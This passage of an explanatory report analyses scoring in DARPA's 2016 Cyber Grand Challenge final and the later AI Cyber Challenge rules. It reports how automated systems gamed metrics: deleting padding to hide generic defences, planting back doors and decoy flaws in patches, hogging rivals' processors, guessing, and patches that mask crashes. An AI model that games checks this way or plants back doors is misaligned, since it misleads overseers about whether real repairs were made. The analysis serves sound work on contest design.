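Accounts of when Mayhem failed seem to conflict. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reported a crash more than halfway through. Team Shellphish dated Mayhem's last flag to round 49, and the independent analyst thought it had done nothing for about the last 30 rounds. Tyler Nighswander, a member of Mayhem's team, gave the earliest date, writing in *CGC Wrapup Video* (2017) that the system "started degrading around round 30".

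These accounts are consistent if Mayhem slowed down gradually. Its builders told Vamosi that data had probably arrived faster than Mayhem could process it, so it fell further behind and eventually sent submissions for rounds that had already ended. The contest's server rejected them. The scores fit this explanation. Mayhem made its last real gains over the idle baseline in rounds 33 to 37, and it matched the baseline exactly from round 71 to round 94.

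One team member also remembered a brief revival near the end, when a service stayed in play long enough for an outdated submission to count. This may be why Mayhem lost 100 points against the baseline in round 95.

The team noticed the problem during the event and asked DARPA to restart the machine. DARPA checked that its own equipment wasn't at fault, then refused because the rules required full autonomy. The team assumed it had lost until rough arithmetic during the live show suggested that a silent system might still be earning enough points to win. Rebert later called being down "a pretty good strategy". Mayhem had few patches to slow its services and faced few attacks.

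### Weak systems or a weak design

The independent analyst thought doing nothing scored well because the problem was hard and the systems were still immature, not because the organisers were at fault, and expected the result to become less likely as the systems improved. The organisers wanted systems that could understand a flaw well enough to prove it and repair it, and the formula gave its highest score to a system that did both.

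The arithmetic supports part of this defence. If rivals had broken 70% of services, as Shellphish expected, patching early would have been an excellent policy. Nighswander suggested, half joking, that most programs survived because Mayhem, which had exploited 11 services while it was working, was broken for so much of the contest. Attacks succeeded against at least one system in 29% of service-rounds during the first 30 rounds and in 13% afterwards. Rebert also thought that Mayhem's absence had made attacks scarcer, which would mean its failure helped to protect its own lead, though he allowed that the later programs might simply have been different.

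But the organisers had no guarantee that the systems would attack well. A security score that depends on how well the other entrants attack can't distinguish a repaired service from a flawed one when those entrants are weak.

Reference PoVs would have allowed that distinction. The organisers had doubted that such PoVs would work against programs that systems had changed, but the PoVs would still have worked against unchanged ones. If one had succeeded against every unchanged service in every round, an idle system would have scored 142,200 points, far below last place. Mayhem would also have lost points on most of its services, so the winner might have been different.

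Price and colleagues partly accepted this criticism. They wrote that reference PoVs might have given teams more reason to defend their services and let the systems show the patching skill they had demonstrated in the qualifier. However, reference PoVs would not have covered unintended flaws, which only rival systems' attacks could reveal. In a message reproduced by Auto (2017), in *DARPA CGC Recap*, the organiser Chris Eagle reported that at least five of the 20 broken challenge sets had contained flaws their authors never intended.

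## How functionality and speed were measured in 2016

In the final, patching lost teams points through downtime and because some patches broke services or slowed them down. At least one system also withdrew good patches because of misleading measurements. All these losses came through the availability score. The organisers also hoped that this score would steer teams towards targeted patches, but it largely failed to do so.

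### What the score counted

Availability was the lower of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for functionality and one for performance.

The functionality score depended on the share of test requests that a service answered correctly. Each program's author supplied a generator that could produce thousands of tests, each with its own logic for checking the reply. The systems could see most of the tests in their network traffic, but Team Shellphish noted that DARPA reserved the right to keep some secret. A reply that arrived too late counted as a failure, so a very slow program could score lower on functionality as well as performance.

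For performance, the organisers compared the patched program's use of resources with that of a reference version. They allowed some increase for free:

| Resource | Free increase in the qualifier | Free increase in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 10% | 5% |
| Processor time | 10% | 5% |
| Elapsed (wall-clock) time | not measured | 5% |
| File size | 40% | 20% |

The organisers divided the increase in file size by four, then took the largest of that figure and the increases in memory use, processor time and elapsed time. If the patched mail server used 3% more memory and 12% more processor time, took 8% longer to run, and had a 40% larger file, the file-size figure would be 10%. The largest figure would then be the 12% for processor time, well over the 5% allowance.

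Price and colleagues then converted this figure into a score using a curve that fell faster than a straight line, to separate the better teams more clearly. In the qualifier, the score reached zero at an overhead of 100%. They scored the share of passed tests in a similar way.

Only the worst figure counted, so improving any of the others didn't raise the score. The mail server in the example would score the same if its file hadn't grown at all. This is partly why Trail of Bits lost so much in the qualifier by using more processor time to save memory.

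### Making generic defences expensive

The organisers had decided not to ban any method of defence, but they tried to discourage some by deducting points for extra memory and processor time. Under this scoring, a system that adds one length check to the mail server should have an advantage over one that guards every memory access.

Price and colleagues were thinking particularly of control flow integrity, a generic defence that checks a program's jumps from one part of its code to another. They didn't think applying it liberally would advance the state of the art. They also wanted defences that industry would adopt, and knew many earlier ones had failed because they slowed software down. The 5% allowance matched the limit in an earlier Microsoft contest for security defences.

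However, percentages work badly for very small programs. Computers allocate memory in fixed blocks called pages, and the organisers counted whole pages. If the mail server used ten pages, one extra page would add 10%, twice the allowance. Price and colleagues acknowledged that one more page might reduce some services' availability to zero. Processor time had the same problem, because even a small addition is a large proportion of a very short run.

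A competitor had complained about the memory limits shortly before the qualifier. DARPA replied that it measured each replacement against a version patched by a human expert, which proved that a defence with acceptable overhead existed. It added that human experts had traditionally been good at using few memory pages, and it did not change the rule.

### The PDF in every program

To compensate for the programs' small size, the organisers' build process added the same PDF document to every program, along with code that calculated a checksum from the document's contents. The services could work without either, but the padding raised the starting figures for memory and time, so that a small addition became a smaller percentage.

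Suppose it raised the mail server's memory from 10 pages to 100. One extra page would then add 1% instead of 10%, so a length check would easily fit within the allowance. But a system could also delete the padding, which would shrink the server back to 10 pages while the scoring still compared it with 100. The system could then add 95 pages of defences, more than nine times the size of the real program, before it lost a point.

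Teams could learn this during the testing phase before the final. Price and colleagues found that many patched programs in the final used significantly fewer resources than the originals, and that teams had deployed generic defences with little loss of availability.

Members of Shellphish understood the PDF differently. In *Mechanical Phish*, Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) suggested that the organisers had included it to test whether a system's tools could remove it safely, and to reward those that could. Some programs also used data from the PDF for other purposes, so careless deletion would break them. DARPA never told the teams whether the PDF would appear in the final, so they had to prepare for programs without it too. The organisers' account, that the PDF was a cushion for small programs, is better evidence of what they intended, but the competitors' reading was reasonable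 from outside.

Mechanical Phish also reduced overhead by optimising the programs themselves. The organisers had compiled most of them without the usual optimisations, so the system removed unnecessary copying and kept more values in the processor's fast internal storage. Team Shellphish reported that its patches often had no overall overhead as a result. Availability couldn't exceed 1, so a program that ran faster than the original gained no extra points, but the optimisations helped offset the overhead of hardening. Mechanical Phish's hardening in the final was entirely generic, using no knowledge of the particular flaw even when the system had found one.

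None of this harmed users, since a mail server works just as well without an unused PDF and better if it runs faster. But the organisers had wanted the formula to favour systems that understood the flaws, and it no longer did. Price and colleagues concluded that availability limits alone cannot enforce targeted patches on small programs. Larger programs might have suited the plan better, because a length check would barely change their total resource use, while guards on every memory access would still add up.

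### Patches that broke services

Before the final, Shellphish tested its patching methods on all the publicly released competition programs, compiled in several ways. It estimated that a patch had less than a 2% chance of breaking a program or reducing its performance below 85%. The team therefore dropped thorough testing during the event, and Mechanical Phish checked only that each patched program didn't crash on a few simple inputs, such as a single letter or some blank lines.

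The system produced patches for 78 of the 82 challenge sets in the final and later withdrew 17 of them (22%), more than ten times the predicted rate. It withdrew 10 because they had broken the program and 7 because they had made it too slow. The team's test programs may have been too easy, since DARPA had told the challenge authors to make the final's programs more difficult. Some of the withdrawals may also have been mistakes, because the performance feedback could attribute a problem to the wrong program.

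There was also a trade-off between the two halves of the availability score. Mechanical Phish could generate three versions of each patch. The fastest was the most likely to break the program, while the most reliable was the slowest and used the most memory.

During the final, DARPA gave the systems no way to score a patch before putting it into service. A system learned that a patch was bad only after losing a round to downtime, and then had to decide whether to lose another to remove it. Shellphish set its threshold for withdrawing a patch at about 85%, which it called a "guesstimate". At an availability of 0.85, a service that nobody attacks earns 170 points a round instead of 200. Restoring the original gains 30 points a round but first forfeits 170, so it takes about six rounds to recover the loss. If a rival can break the original, restoring it makes the score worse.

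Rubeus, the system from Deep Red, had the worst single round of any finalist. The table compares its scores with fuzyll's estimate of what a system that did nothing would have scored.

| Round | Rubeus | Idle system |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,193 | 2,600 |
| 26 | 1,687 | 2,700 |
| 27 | 744 | 2,800 |
| 28 | 1,002 | 2,800 |
| 29 | 1,353 | 2,800 |
| 30 | 2,281 | 2,900 |

Attacks alone can't explain Rubeus's score of 744, because a system with perfect availability would have earned at least 1,500 points even if rivals had broken all 15 services. Rubeus must have lost most of its points to poor availability or downtime. Over rounds 26 to 29 it fell 6,314 points behind an idle system, and it finished the contest only 2,693 points short of third place.

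MIT Lincoln Laboratory's official record of the event, *Scores as of this round*, shows that Deep Red replaced several programs and their network filters during the slump. But more than ten services, at 200 points each, would have had to be down at once to account for the round 27 score. Broken patches or slow filters could have contributed, and so could interference between services, which Deep Red told Shellphish it had suffered. The round totals don't separate these causes.

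### Errors in the measurements

Before the qualifier, a competitor worried that the results might not be repeatable, and DARPA replied that it continually retested its scoring process. It also gave teams a simpler timing tool and reported that, over 100 test runs, the tool's overhead figures differed from the official ones by an average of 0.5%.

Performance in the final was harder to measure because the organisers added elapsed time. They expected teams to shift a lot of work into the network filters and wanted to count the delay this would cause. But elapsed time also depends on when the operating system runs a program and on small network delays, which matter a lot for a service that finishes quickly. Price and colleagues got repeatable results only after they moved all the infrastructure to a different operating system and tuned it carefully. They later advised other organisers to avoid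 the measure. Only two teams used filters. Some of the others told the organisers that they had avoided them because they couldn't predict the performance penalty.

In practice sessions, Shellphish's measurements of a patched program's overhead differed from DARPA's by about 10%, twice the overhead allowed without penalty. DARPA's figures for the same program also changed from round to round.

After the event, the team looked at how each system's services had scored in their first round of play, before anyone could have patched them. Every system was running identical programs, so the scores should have been identical too. The averages were:

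| System | Average first-round availability |
|---|---|
| Jima | 0.9985 |
| Mayhem | 0.9978 |
| Crspy | 0.9975 |
| Xandra | 0.9973 |
| Galactica | 0.9971 |
| Rubeus | 0.9917 |
| Mechanical Phish | 0.9824 |

The scoring did not penalize the first 5% of any measured overhead. An unpatched program could score below 1 only if the measurement was wrong by more than 5% or some of the test requests failed. The averages therefore obscure a smaller number of large errors.

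A spread of 1.6 percentage points was large enough that it could change the rankings. Team Shellphish calculated that if the luckiest and unluckiest systems had swapped luck, their relative scores would have shifted by 3.2%. Second and third place were 2.9% apart, and the gaps between third and sixth place were all smaller. If only Mechanical Phish and Xandra had swapped averages for the whole event, Mechanical Phish would have taken second place by about 190 points, though Mayhem would still have won.

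These calculations assume that the first-round differences lasted throughout the event, but the round-by-round scores cast some doubt on that. In round 1, no system had a patch in service or a successful attack, so perfect measurements would have given each 2,600 points. Rubeus scored exactly 2,600, although its average over all first rounds was the second worst. The other six scored between 2,575 and 2,583, with Mechanical Phish last. Much later, Mayhem matched the score of a perfectly available idle system for 24 rounds in a row. The errors seem to have been intermittent, so their exact effect on the ranking is unknown, but the scoring was not precise enough to separate teams that finished 1% apart.

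### One slow program and many withdrawn patches

A larger error affected Mechanical Phish midway through the final. In round 39 it patched a service called NRFIN_00066, and over the next two rounds the measured performance of all its other patched services dropped sharply. The system followed its usual rule and restored the originals, which took each service down for another round.

Its score fell from 2,792 in round 39 to 1,048 in round 40 and didn't recover until round 43. An idle system would have earned 4,892 more points over rounds 40 to 42, nearly twice the margin by which Mechanical Phish kept third place.

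Team Shellphish called this "cross-talk" in the scoring, and said that Deep Red and CodeJitsu had been affected by it too. Price and colleagues described what appears to be the same case as a self-inflicted denial of service. All of a team's services ran on one shared computer, and one of them was using so much processor time that it slowed the rest. They agreed that the system had been wrong to withdraw patches from services that were working perfectly. (One team deliberately exploited the shared computer to slow its rivals' services.)

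DARPA knew about a similar effect before the final. In June 2016, a competitor reported that overloading the network filter had slowed every service on its computer, and asked for a separate filter for each service. DARPA refused, saying that competition for shared resources was a real-world constraint and had always been part of capture-the-flag contests.

If a patched program uses up a real server's resources, the other services and their users suffer, so it is fair for the total score to fall. But the systems also used these figures to judge individual patches, and the figures were misleading for that purpose. A human administrator who saw every service slow down at once would probably look for a common cause. Mechanical Phish treated each low figure as evidence against the patch on that service, and so removed protection from programs that had nothing wrong with them.

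### What secrecy achieved

DARPA published the penalty-free allowances for the final and warned teams that scores would fall more than proportionally to the damage. It had released the exact curves for the qualifier but not for the final. When competitors asked for more detail, it offered them practice sessions on the real scoring system instead. It withheld the measurement code because it knew of no technology that could guarantee the code's integrity once adversaries had studied it.

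The practice sessions were of limited use. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, the sessions began without warning and lasted about 30 minutes, enough for five rounds. Only one team could use the system at a time, and a team whose machine wasn't ready missed its turn. Shellphish's database was offline during one session, so team members ran the parts of their system by hand and kept records on paper. The feedback was also wrong for a while. DARPA's *Event FAQ* acknowledges that during the March 2016 trials, the scoring system applied a maximum to the reported performance values instead of a minimum.

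The scoring still confused people during the final, when the live show displayed two contradictory versions of the overall formula. fuzyll suspected that teams had put less effort into attack and availability because they were unsure of the rules.

Price and colleagues regretted the secrecy about the measurements in both the qualifier and the final. They had wanted the measurements to guide teams towards targeted patches, which could work only if teams knew what the organisers were measuring. They thought it would have been clearer to tell teams plainly that the organisers would count the processor cycles a program used while running its own code than to leave teams to work this out from test results.

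Shoshitaishvili and colleagues accepted that secrecy can prevent gaming when people can adapt during an event, but argued that in a fully automatic contest it mainly stopped the machines from making intelligent decisions about their patches. This understates DARPA's concern, because the engineers could have spent the months before the final tuning their systems to a published curve. But secrecy did not prevent the most effective way around the measurements, which was deleting the PDF. Teams already knew that memory and processor time counted, so they could benefit from the deletion without knowing the curve. Without it, however, they could not work out how many points a slower program would lose, and therefore whether a patch was worth keeping.

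## Patches and attacks aimed at opponents

DARPA kept its performance measurements secret, but whenever a CRS in the 2016 final submitted a replacement binary or a network filter, all six rivals could download it. The organisers called this consensus evaluation and hoped that rivals would find and beat weak patches. In practice, the systems hardly studied one another's patches, and several teams added code to their patches to mislead or obstruct anyone who tried.

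### How consensus evaluation worked

In the qualifier, patches that only rearranged a program's memory had done well because nobody could adapt an attack to them. Team Shellphish saw consensus evaluation as a way to prevent such "chump" patches, which work only as long as attackers don't know what has changed. Price and colleagues gave another reason for consensus evaluation, which was to give rivals a chance to find any new flaw that a patch introduced by accident.

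LegitBS's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), written about three months before the final, called the format a "massive new development" for hacking contests. DARPA's published timing rules gave rivals a head start. The table traces a mail server patch that a CRS submits in round 10.

| Round | The patching team | Its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Submits the patch while the original stays in service | Can attack the original |
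| 11 | Scores zero for the service while DARPA inspects the patch | Can download the patch and submit a new PoV |
| 12 | Has the patch in service | Can hit the patch with the new PoV |

A fast rival could attack a patch in the first round it was in use. Rounds averaged under six minutes, which left little time for analysis, but most services stayed in play for many rounds, so a slower rival could attack later.

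Price and colleagues found no evidence that any team exploited a flaw that another team's patch had accidentally introduced. This is weak evidence that such flaws were rare, because the systems don't seem to have searched hard for them. Mechanical Phish ran its most powerful tools only on the original programs. It gave rivals' patches a quick analysis, enough to adjust an existing attack if a patch had only moved things around in memory. Team Shellphish knew of no team that did more. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers tested the patches themselves, using every team's PoVs.

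### Patches that obstructed analysis

Team Shellphish considered rivals' patches too "dangerous" to analyse closely. Teams were allowed to add code that interfered with analysis, and they could easily write code that crashed a rival's tools or made them use up time and memory. Shellphish did not dare to run its heavier tools on such programs because nobody could restart the tools during the event.

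The team behind Mechanical Phish knew the danger well, because its own patches contained code of this kind. Some of it froze a widely used emulator, a program that imitates another computer. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, it also unintentionally froze the display system for the organisers' live show while the system was visualising an attack on one of Mechanical Phish's patches. The display used results that the contest had already recorded, so the freeze didn't affect the scores, but it suggests that the organisers hadn't foreseen all the consequences of allowing such code.

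The code also worked against the purpose of consensus evaluation. Mechanical Phish's hardening sometimes left a flaw exploitable and only forced attackers to adapt their PoVs to the patched program, which the extra code made harder. Together, the hardening and the extra code brought back much of the security through obscurity that publishing the patches was supposed to remove. This may have protected well against a machine with a few minutes per round and no human help, but a real attacker could spend weeks on the same patch and work around a crashed tool.

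### The decoy flaw

One team put a decoy in most of its replacement binaries, a simple memory flaw much like the one in the mail server. A rival's analysis tools could easily find and trigger the flaw, but the program could never reach it on the contest's hardware. Price and colleagues called the decoy an effective countermeasure.

In *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event*, Thompson (2018) found that some rivals had even abandoned working PoVs to attack the decoy. However, the code that steered the program towards or away from the decoy seems to have contained a bug. It crashed the team's services many times and lowered their availability, so the decoy may have lost the team more points than it saved.

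Price and colleagues did not suggest that the decoy broke any rule, and DARPA had anticipated the general method. Six weeks before the final, DARPA reserved the right to secure the contest against "execution divergence attacks", which exploit differences in how a program runs on different machines, and warned that approaches relying on hardware quirks might fail. But that warning was about threats to the contest, and the decoy was aimed only at rivals.

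Real defenders also use decoys, called "honeypots", to waste attackers' time and learn their methods. The technique therefore had some practical value, but it was a poor substitute for a repair. If rivals gave up working attacks to chase the decoy, the flaws those attacks exploited were probably still there.

### Back doors against copying

Consensus evaluation also let a team submit a rival's patch as its own. The human contest at DEF CON used the same format that year, and LegitBS treated copying as normal play when it explained the rules, giving the example of a fictional team that takes a rival's patch because it is smaller and faster than the one the team was working on. DARPA answered "Yes" when a competitor asked whether rivals could reuse parts of its patches in the machine final.

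Some teams had complained to the organisers that copying rivals' patches would be free-riding. Several responded by putting back doors in their own patches. These were deliberate flaws that only the team that wrote the patch could use to break into a rival's copy. Mechanical Phish put a back door in every patch it submitted, and designed each one so that a rival couldn't open it within the contest's ten-second limit. Nobody redeployed a patch that contained a back door, so none was ever used.

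Price and colleagues had anticipated the back doors and thought they would discourage free-riding. It is hard to tell whether the back doors had this effect, because a CRS may already have had enough reason not to copy a patch. Copying meant a round of downtime, like any other replacement, and the CRS would first have had to analyse the rival's patch to find out whether it was any good.

The back doors were a poor fit for the contest's purpose, because no company would knowingly install an update that contained one. But a team had no reason to attack itself, so a patch with a back door that rival teams could not open scored the same as a patch without one.

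Copying another team's patch was not obviously bad for security, since users outside a contest are supposed to install good patches that others have written. In the final, however, copying would have given a team credit for a repair that its own system hadn't made.

### Attacks that cost nothing to try

The scoring formula did not penalize failed attacks. A team could launch a PoV up to ten times per round against each service of each rival, and Team Shellphish adopted a policy it called "Total War", attacking as early and as often as possible. The team saw only one reason to hold back, which was that a victim might steal the PoV, but its system, Mechanical Phish, could not reliably tell which rivals already had one.

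A few teams went further and launched generic PoVs whenever they had no working attack. The lucky guess at a service's secret bytes came from one of these. If the protected page was the usual 4,096 bytes long, each guess had about a one-in-a-million chance of matching four consecutive bytes somewhere on it. A team that used every attempt in the final for guessing would have made about 80,000 guesses, with less than a one-in-ten chance of at least one hit. If a guess hit an otherwise secure service, the victim would have lost 100 points, and the guesser would have gained about 33 if the guesser's own copy was secure and fully available.

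Guessing gained almost nothing, but the scoring formula didn't penalize it. It still did some harm to the team that tried it, because at least twice the team's CRS replaced a working PoV with a guess and stopped scoring against that target.

Price and colleagues pointed out that failed attacks could also be useful because they gave the target more traffic to filter and analyse, and could hide real attacks among false ones. Mayhem's attempts to scare rivals into patching also relied on the freedom to launch attacks that failed.

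The rules allowed all of this. The organisers capped the number of attempts, which shows that they had expected some teams to send too much traffic, and the cap also limited guessing. But a PoV was supposed to prove that a system had found a flaw, which a correct guess did not do. Penalising failed attempts would have discouraged guessing, but also honest attempts against patches that a system couldn't safely analyse.

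### Attacks that slowed a rival's other services

One team wrote its PoVs to keep the victim's processor busy after they had stolen the secret and scored. Because all of a team's services ran on one computer, this could slow down services that the attacker hadn't broken into and lower their availability scores.

Price and colleagues called it a "clever hack" and nicknamed it a Type 3 PoV because the contest officially recognised only two types. They didn't measure whether it lowered anyone's score, but thought it probably could have, since at least two teams had badly slowed their own services by accident. A victim would also have had trouble tracing the cause, because the slowdown appeared in unrelated services. A system that responded by withdrawing sound patches, as Mechanical Phish did during its own slowdown, would have lost still more points.

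The organisers had worked to stop teams from flooding one another's services with traffic, but had left open this other way of overloading a computer. Price and colleagues thought their decision to count elapsed time had probably encouraged it. They didn't describe it as a breach of the rules.

Real intruders use up their victims' computing power, so the tactic was somewhat realistic. However, it showed no further skill at finding or repairing flaws, since the attack had already succeeded. It also made availability a worse measure of patches, because a team could lose points on a sound patch through a flaw in another program.

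### Protecting the contest itself

The rules banned attacks on the competition's own infrastructure. According to Thompson and Vidas (2018), the government wanted confidence that the winners had earned their share of a prize pool of up to $6.75 million. The competitors were also expert hackers who, with their machines, had written thousands of lines of untrusted code that the organisers had to run.

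Much of the protection came from central submission, which kept the systems from connecting to one another. DARPA also ran each team's programs on separate computers. The contest's operating system offered programs only seven basic operations, compared with more than 300 in Linux, which left much less to attack. DARPA refused to give teams a working copy of the game server so that they couldn't prepare attacks on it. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues wrote that teams therefore had to build much of their own test environment without knowing whether it behaved like the real one.

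The random numbers also had to be unpredictable, because a team that could predict them would know the secret bytes in advance. DARPA calculated their starting value from eight phrases, one from each finalist and one of its own. It published a cryptographic commitment to its own phrase a week before the teams' phrases were due, so it couldn't change its phrase after seeing theirs.

The last safeguard was a vetting system called the CGC Monitor. Thompson and Vidas, in *CGC Monitor*, describe how it ran competitors' patches, PoVs and network filters in a detailed simulation of the contest's computers. It used 32 servers, each with several copies of the simulation. The monitor observed the simulated machines from outside, so the submissions had no monitoring software within reach to tamper with. It looked for signs that a submission was:

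- hijacking the operating system's normal flow of instructions
- changing the tables that control access to memory
- giving itself another user's privileges
- causing the operating system to run code that should not have been running

The round of downtime gave the organisers time to inspect each patch before it went into service. They had much less time to check PoVs, which ran in the round after submission.

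Thompson and Vidas found no attempt to subvert the infrastructure. They checked for attacks on the operating system, so they would not have counted decoys, back doors or PoVs that merely kept a processor busy. Those tactics stayed within the environment the contest gave competitors.

The organisers also used the monitor to work out which flaws the successful PoVs had exploited. It could replay an attack and step backwards from the moment of success to find where the corrupted data had come from. The systems had broken 20 challenge sets, half of them in ways the authors hadn't intended. In six, they exploited a flaw the author didn't know about, and in four they exploited the planted flaw by an unexpected route.

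This analysis was necessary because neither the attacks nor the patches identified the flaws. Thompson said the final had shown quite well that a system could exploit a flaw without understanding what or where it was. He said the patches were no help because they were generic and "didn't really fix the bugs".

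## The AI Cyber Challenge rules against gaming

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023), the first draft of the new rules, draws on Price and colleagues' account of the earlier scoring, which it cites. It includes a goal called "Metagaming", which repeats almost word for word the earlier organisers' hope that teams would not concentrate on defeating the scoring algorithm. This time DARPA also issued written bans on certain kinds of patch and planned to review submissions after the event.

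### How the points added up

The rules for the final are in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), which the agency released on 6 June 2025, about three weeks before the scored round. A CRS received a separate score for each challenge project, and its total was the sum of these:

score = accuracy multiplier × (PoVs + patches + report assessments + bundles)

| Submission | What the CRS had to do | Points |
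|---|---|---|
| PoV | Supply an input that reliably crashes the program | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | Fix at least one flaw and pass the functional tests | 3 to 6 |
| Report assessment | Judge correctly whether a report of a suspected flaw is true | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | Link a PoV, patch or report that concern the same flaw | Up to 7, or a loss |

A PoV had to reach the flaw through a harness, a small program that passes inputs to one part of the project. A flaw that no harness could reach earned no points, however serious it was.

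The value of PoVs, patches and assessments fell steadily, reaching half at the deadline. According to Zhang and colleagues, a CRS had 12 hours to examine a whole project and 6 hours to examine a proposed change to one. A patch submitted three hours into a six-hour window was therefore worth 4.5 points. This rewarded speed but also created an incentive to submit patches before testing them thoroughly.

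Bundles carried more risk because any wrong link made the bundle's value negative. Linking a PoV to the patch that stopped it earned half their combined value, up to 4 points, and a correctly matched report added up to 3 more. The size of a loss depended on the mistake, because the formula used the points that the PoV and patch had earned. Linking a PoV to a good patch for a different flaw could lose 4 points, while linking it to a patch that fixed nothing could lose only 1. Leaving aside the accuracy multiplier, bundling a promptly submitted PoV with a doubtful patch was worthwhile if the patch had more than a 20% chance of working.

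### Whether the accuracy penalty deterred guessing

The accuracy multiplier reduced a CRS's score for a project if many of its submissions there were wrong or redundant. DARPA wanted it to discourage brute force, and also to stop systems from using the scorer as an "oracle", which means learning the answers by watching how it responds to guesses. If *r* is the share of counted submissions that were accurate, the multiplier was:

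multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

The fourth power makes the penalty tiny at first and severe later. DARPA's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the version from March, had used a square instead, which was much harsher:

| Share accurate (*r*) | Points lost, June rule | Points lost, March rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 13% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 81% |

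Suppose a CRS has found a flaw in the mail server, patched it and bundled the two promptly. It has 12 points from three accurate submissions. It suspects a second flaw but can't trigger it, and considers submitting a speculative patch just before the deadline, when a correct patch would earn 3 points. If the patch is wrong, *r* falls to 0.75 and the CRS loses about 0.05 points, so the guess is worth making if it has more than about a 1.5% chance of being right. Under the March rule, a wrong guess would have lost 0.75 points, and the guess would have needed more than a 20% chance of being right.

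The June penalty grows as guesses accumulate. After three wrong patches, submitting another is worthwhile only if it has at least about a 14% chance of success. After ten wrong patches, the CRS would lose 4.2 of its 12 points. So the rule barely discouraged an occasional guess but made indiscriminate guessing a poor strategy.

The multiplier deterred guessing less when a CRS had earned nothing on a project. It applied to each project separately, so the CRS had no points to lose there and its guesses couldn't affect its score elsewhere. If it submitted ten patches promptly and one was right, it would keep about 2 of the 6 points. With one success in a thousand guesses, it would earn almost nothing.

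Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers wanted to tolerate reasonable error rates so that teams could try new techniques. The penalty still affected the ranking. Four of the seven finalists lost less than a point each, but Theori lost 16.3. Without the penalties, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by 7 points. Instead it lost by 8.7 and came third, which paid $1.5 million less than second. The size of Theori's penalty also shows that the multiplier had not stopped the team's system from making many wrong submissions.

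### How the organisers checked a patch

Teams submitted patches as changes to the source code, which the organisers tested one at a time against the original project. The checks ran in this order:

1. Apply the patch to the source code. If the task concerned a proposed change to the project, the organisers applied that change first.
2. Build the project and its harness.
3. Run all the available functional tests, which could include tests the organisers had written themselves.
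4. After the deadline, run the PoVs for each flaw and check that the patched program no longer crashes.

The last step used variant PoVs, which are different inputs that trigger the same flaw. They came from the organisers and every team. A patch had to stop all of them to count as a fix.

Suppose the mail server's missing length check affects both subject lines and sender addresses. Team A finds a PoV with a long subject line and writes a patch that rejects long subjects. The patch stops Team A's PoV, but Team B's PoV has a long address and still crashes the patched server, so Team A gets no points for the patch. Limiting the length of everything copied into that block of memory would have stopped both PoVs.

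This test was much stricter than the 2015 qualifier's, where stopping a single reference PoV was enough to earn points. It also let teams submit patches without finding a PoV themselves, because the organisers could test those patches against other teams' PoVs.

But the test could expose an incomplete patch only if somebody had found a PoV that still worked against it. If neither Team B nor the organisers had tried a long address, Team A's incomplete patch would have passed. The PoVs were also designed to attack the unpatched project. As in the qualifier, nobody studied a patch and then designed an attack to get around it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future competitions could have systems attack one another's patches.

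The organisers grouped PoVs by flaw only after the round, partly by comparing crashes and partly by using their own patches. Under the June rules, a duplicate PoV no longer reduced a team's accuracy if it worked, because more variants meant better testing. This also gave teams an easy way to make rivals' patches fail, by submitting as many variants as possible. However, only a team's last PoV for each flaw scored, so late duplicates reduced its own points.

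A patch that failed the functional tests scored no points but didn't count as inaccurate. DARPA explained that developers normally submit a change, see which automatic tests fail and then revise it. It added that the systems could not always run the tests themselves, so penalising them for failures they couldn't foresee would have been unfair.

The exemption made sense, but it let the systems retry one part of the check without penalty. A CRS could query the status of its patch and keep revising it until the tests passed, though the patch might still change behaviour that no test covered. The CRS could not check in the same way whether its patch had fixed the flaw, because the organisers ran the variant PoVs only after the deadline.

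### Choosing which patches to score

Because one patch can fix several flaws, a CRS could pad its submissions with redundant patches. Suppose the mail server has two flaws. A CRS could submit one patch for the first, another for the second and a third for both. Each patch fixes at least one flaw, so without a further rule the CRS would earn 18 points for two repairs.

The March rules dealt with this by giving points only to a patch that fixed something the CRS's earlier patches hadn't. That stopped the padding but made the order of submission matter. A CRS would earn 12 points if it submitted one narrow patch and then the broad one, but only 6 if it submitted the broad patch first, because the two narrow patches would then count as duplicates. A CRS also had little reason to replace a weak patch with a better one, since the replacement would score nothing and reduce the CRS's accuracy.

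In June the organisers introduced a selection process, which they ran after the deadline on all of a CRS's patches for a project. It favoured patches that fixed specific flaws, then the smallest set that fixed as many flaws as possible, and then the most recent versions. The number of scoring patches could not exceed the number of flaws fixed. In the example, the two narrow patches would together score 12 points, and the broad patch would count as inaccurate, reducing the total by about 1%.

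DARPA said the process was meant to match the score to real-world value, let systems improve their patches, and remove opportunities to cheat. The first two aims conflict to some extent with the accuracy rule, because a superseded patch still counted as inaccurate. A CRS that corrected its own mistake could still lose accuracy for the original patch, and the new patch earned fewer points because it came later.

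The preference for specific patches also affected honest strategies. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes how the team 42-b3yond-6ug used "super patches", which could fix two or more bugs at once even if the bugs seemed unrelated. A patch was worth at most 6 points however many flaws it fixed, so a team would generally earn more by splitting such a repair into separate patches. Separate patches suit a maintainer who wants to review each change individually, but a single patch may be better engineering when several flaws have a common cause.

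### What the written rules banned

The organisers also listed approaches that would lead to disqualification. The first was "superman defenses", their term for unrealistic patches that hide a problem. Their example was a patch for a double free, an error in which a program frees the same block of memory twice. Deleting every call that frees memory would prevent the error, but the program would then never release any memory.

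The tests might not have caught such a patch, because a program that leaks memory can run normally for a while. The 2016 availability score might have caught it, because that score included memory use. The AI Cyber Challenge did not score performance, so it depended more on the written rule and on reviewers.

A second rule banned "malicious patches", which included any that added new functionality or were meant to score without fixing a flaw. It specifically covered patches that hid a flaw from the sanitizers, which are checks built into a program to detect errors such as invalid memory accesses. DARPA gave the example of moving the vulnerable code into a separate process to isolate it or avoid detection. A patch that made the program exit just before a crash, like those in the 2015 qualifier, might well have broken this rule too.

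Isolation can be a real defence because it limits what an attacker can reach after exploiting a flaw. Banning it excluded some useful security work, but it made the score a better measure of whether a system could repair the code.

Other rules covered ways to pass the checks or find the flaws without doing the intended work:

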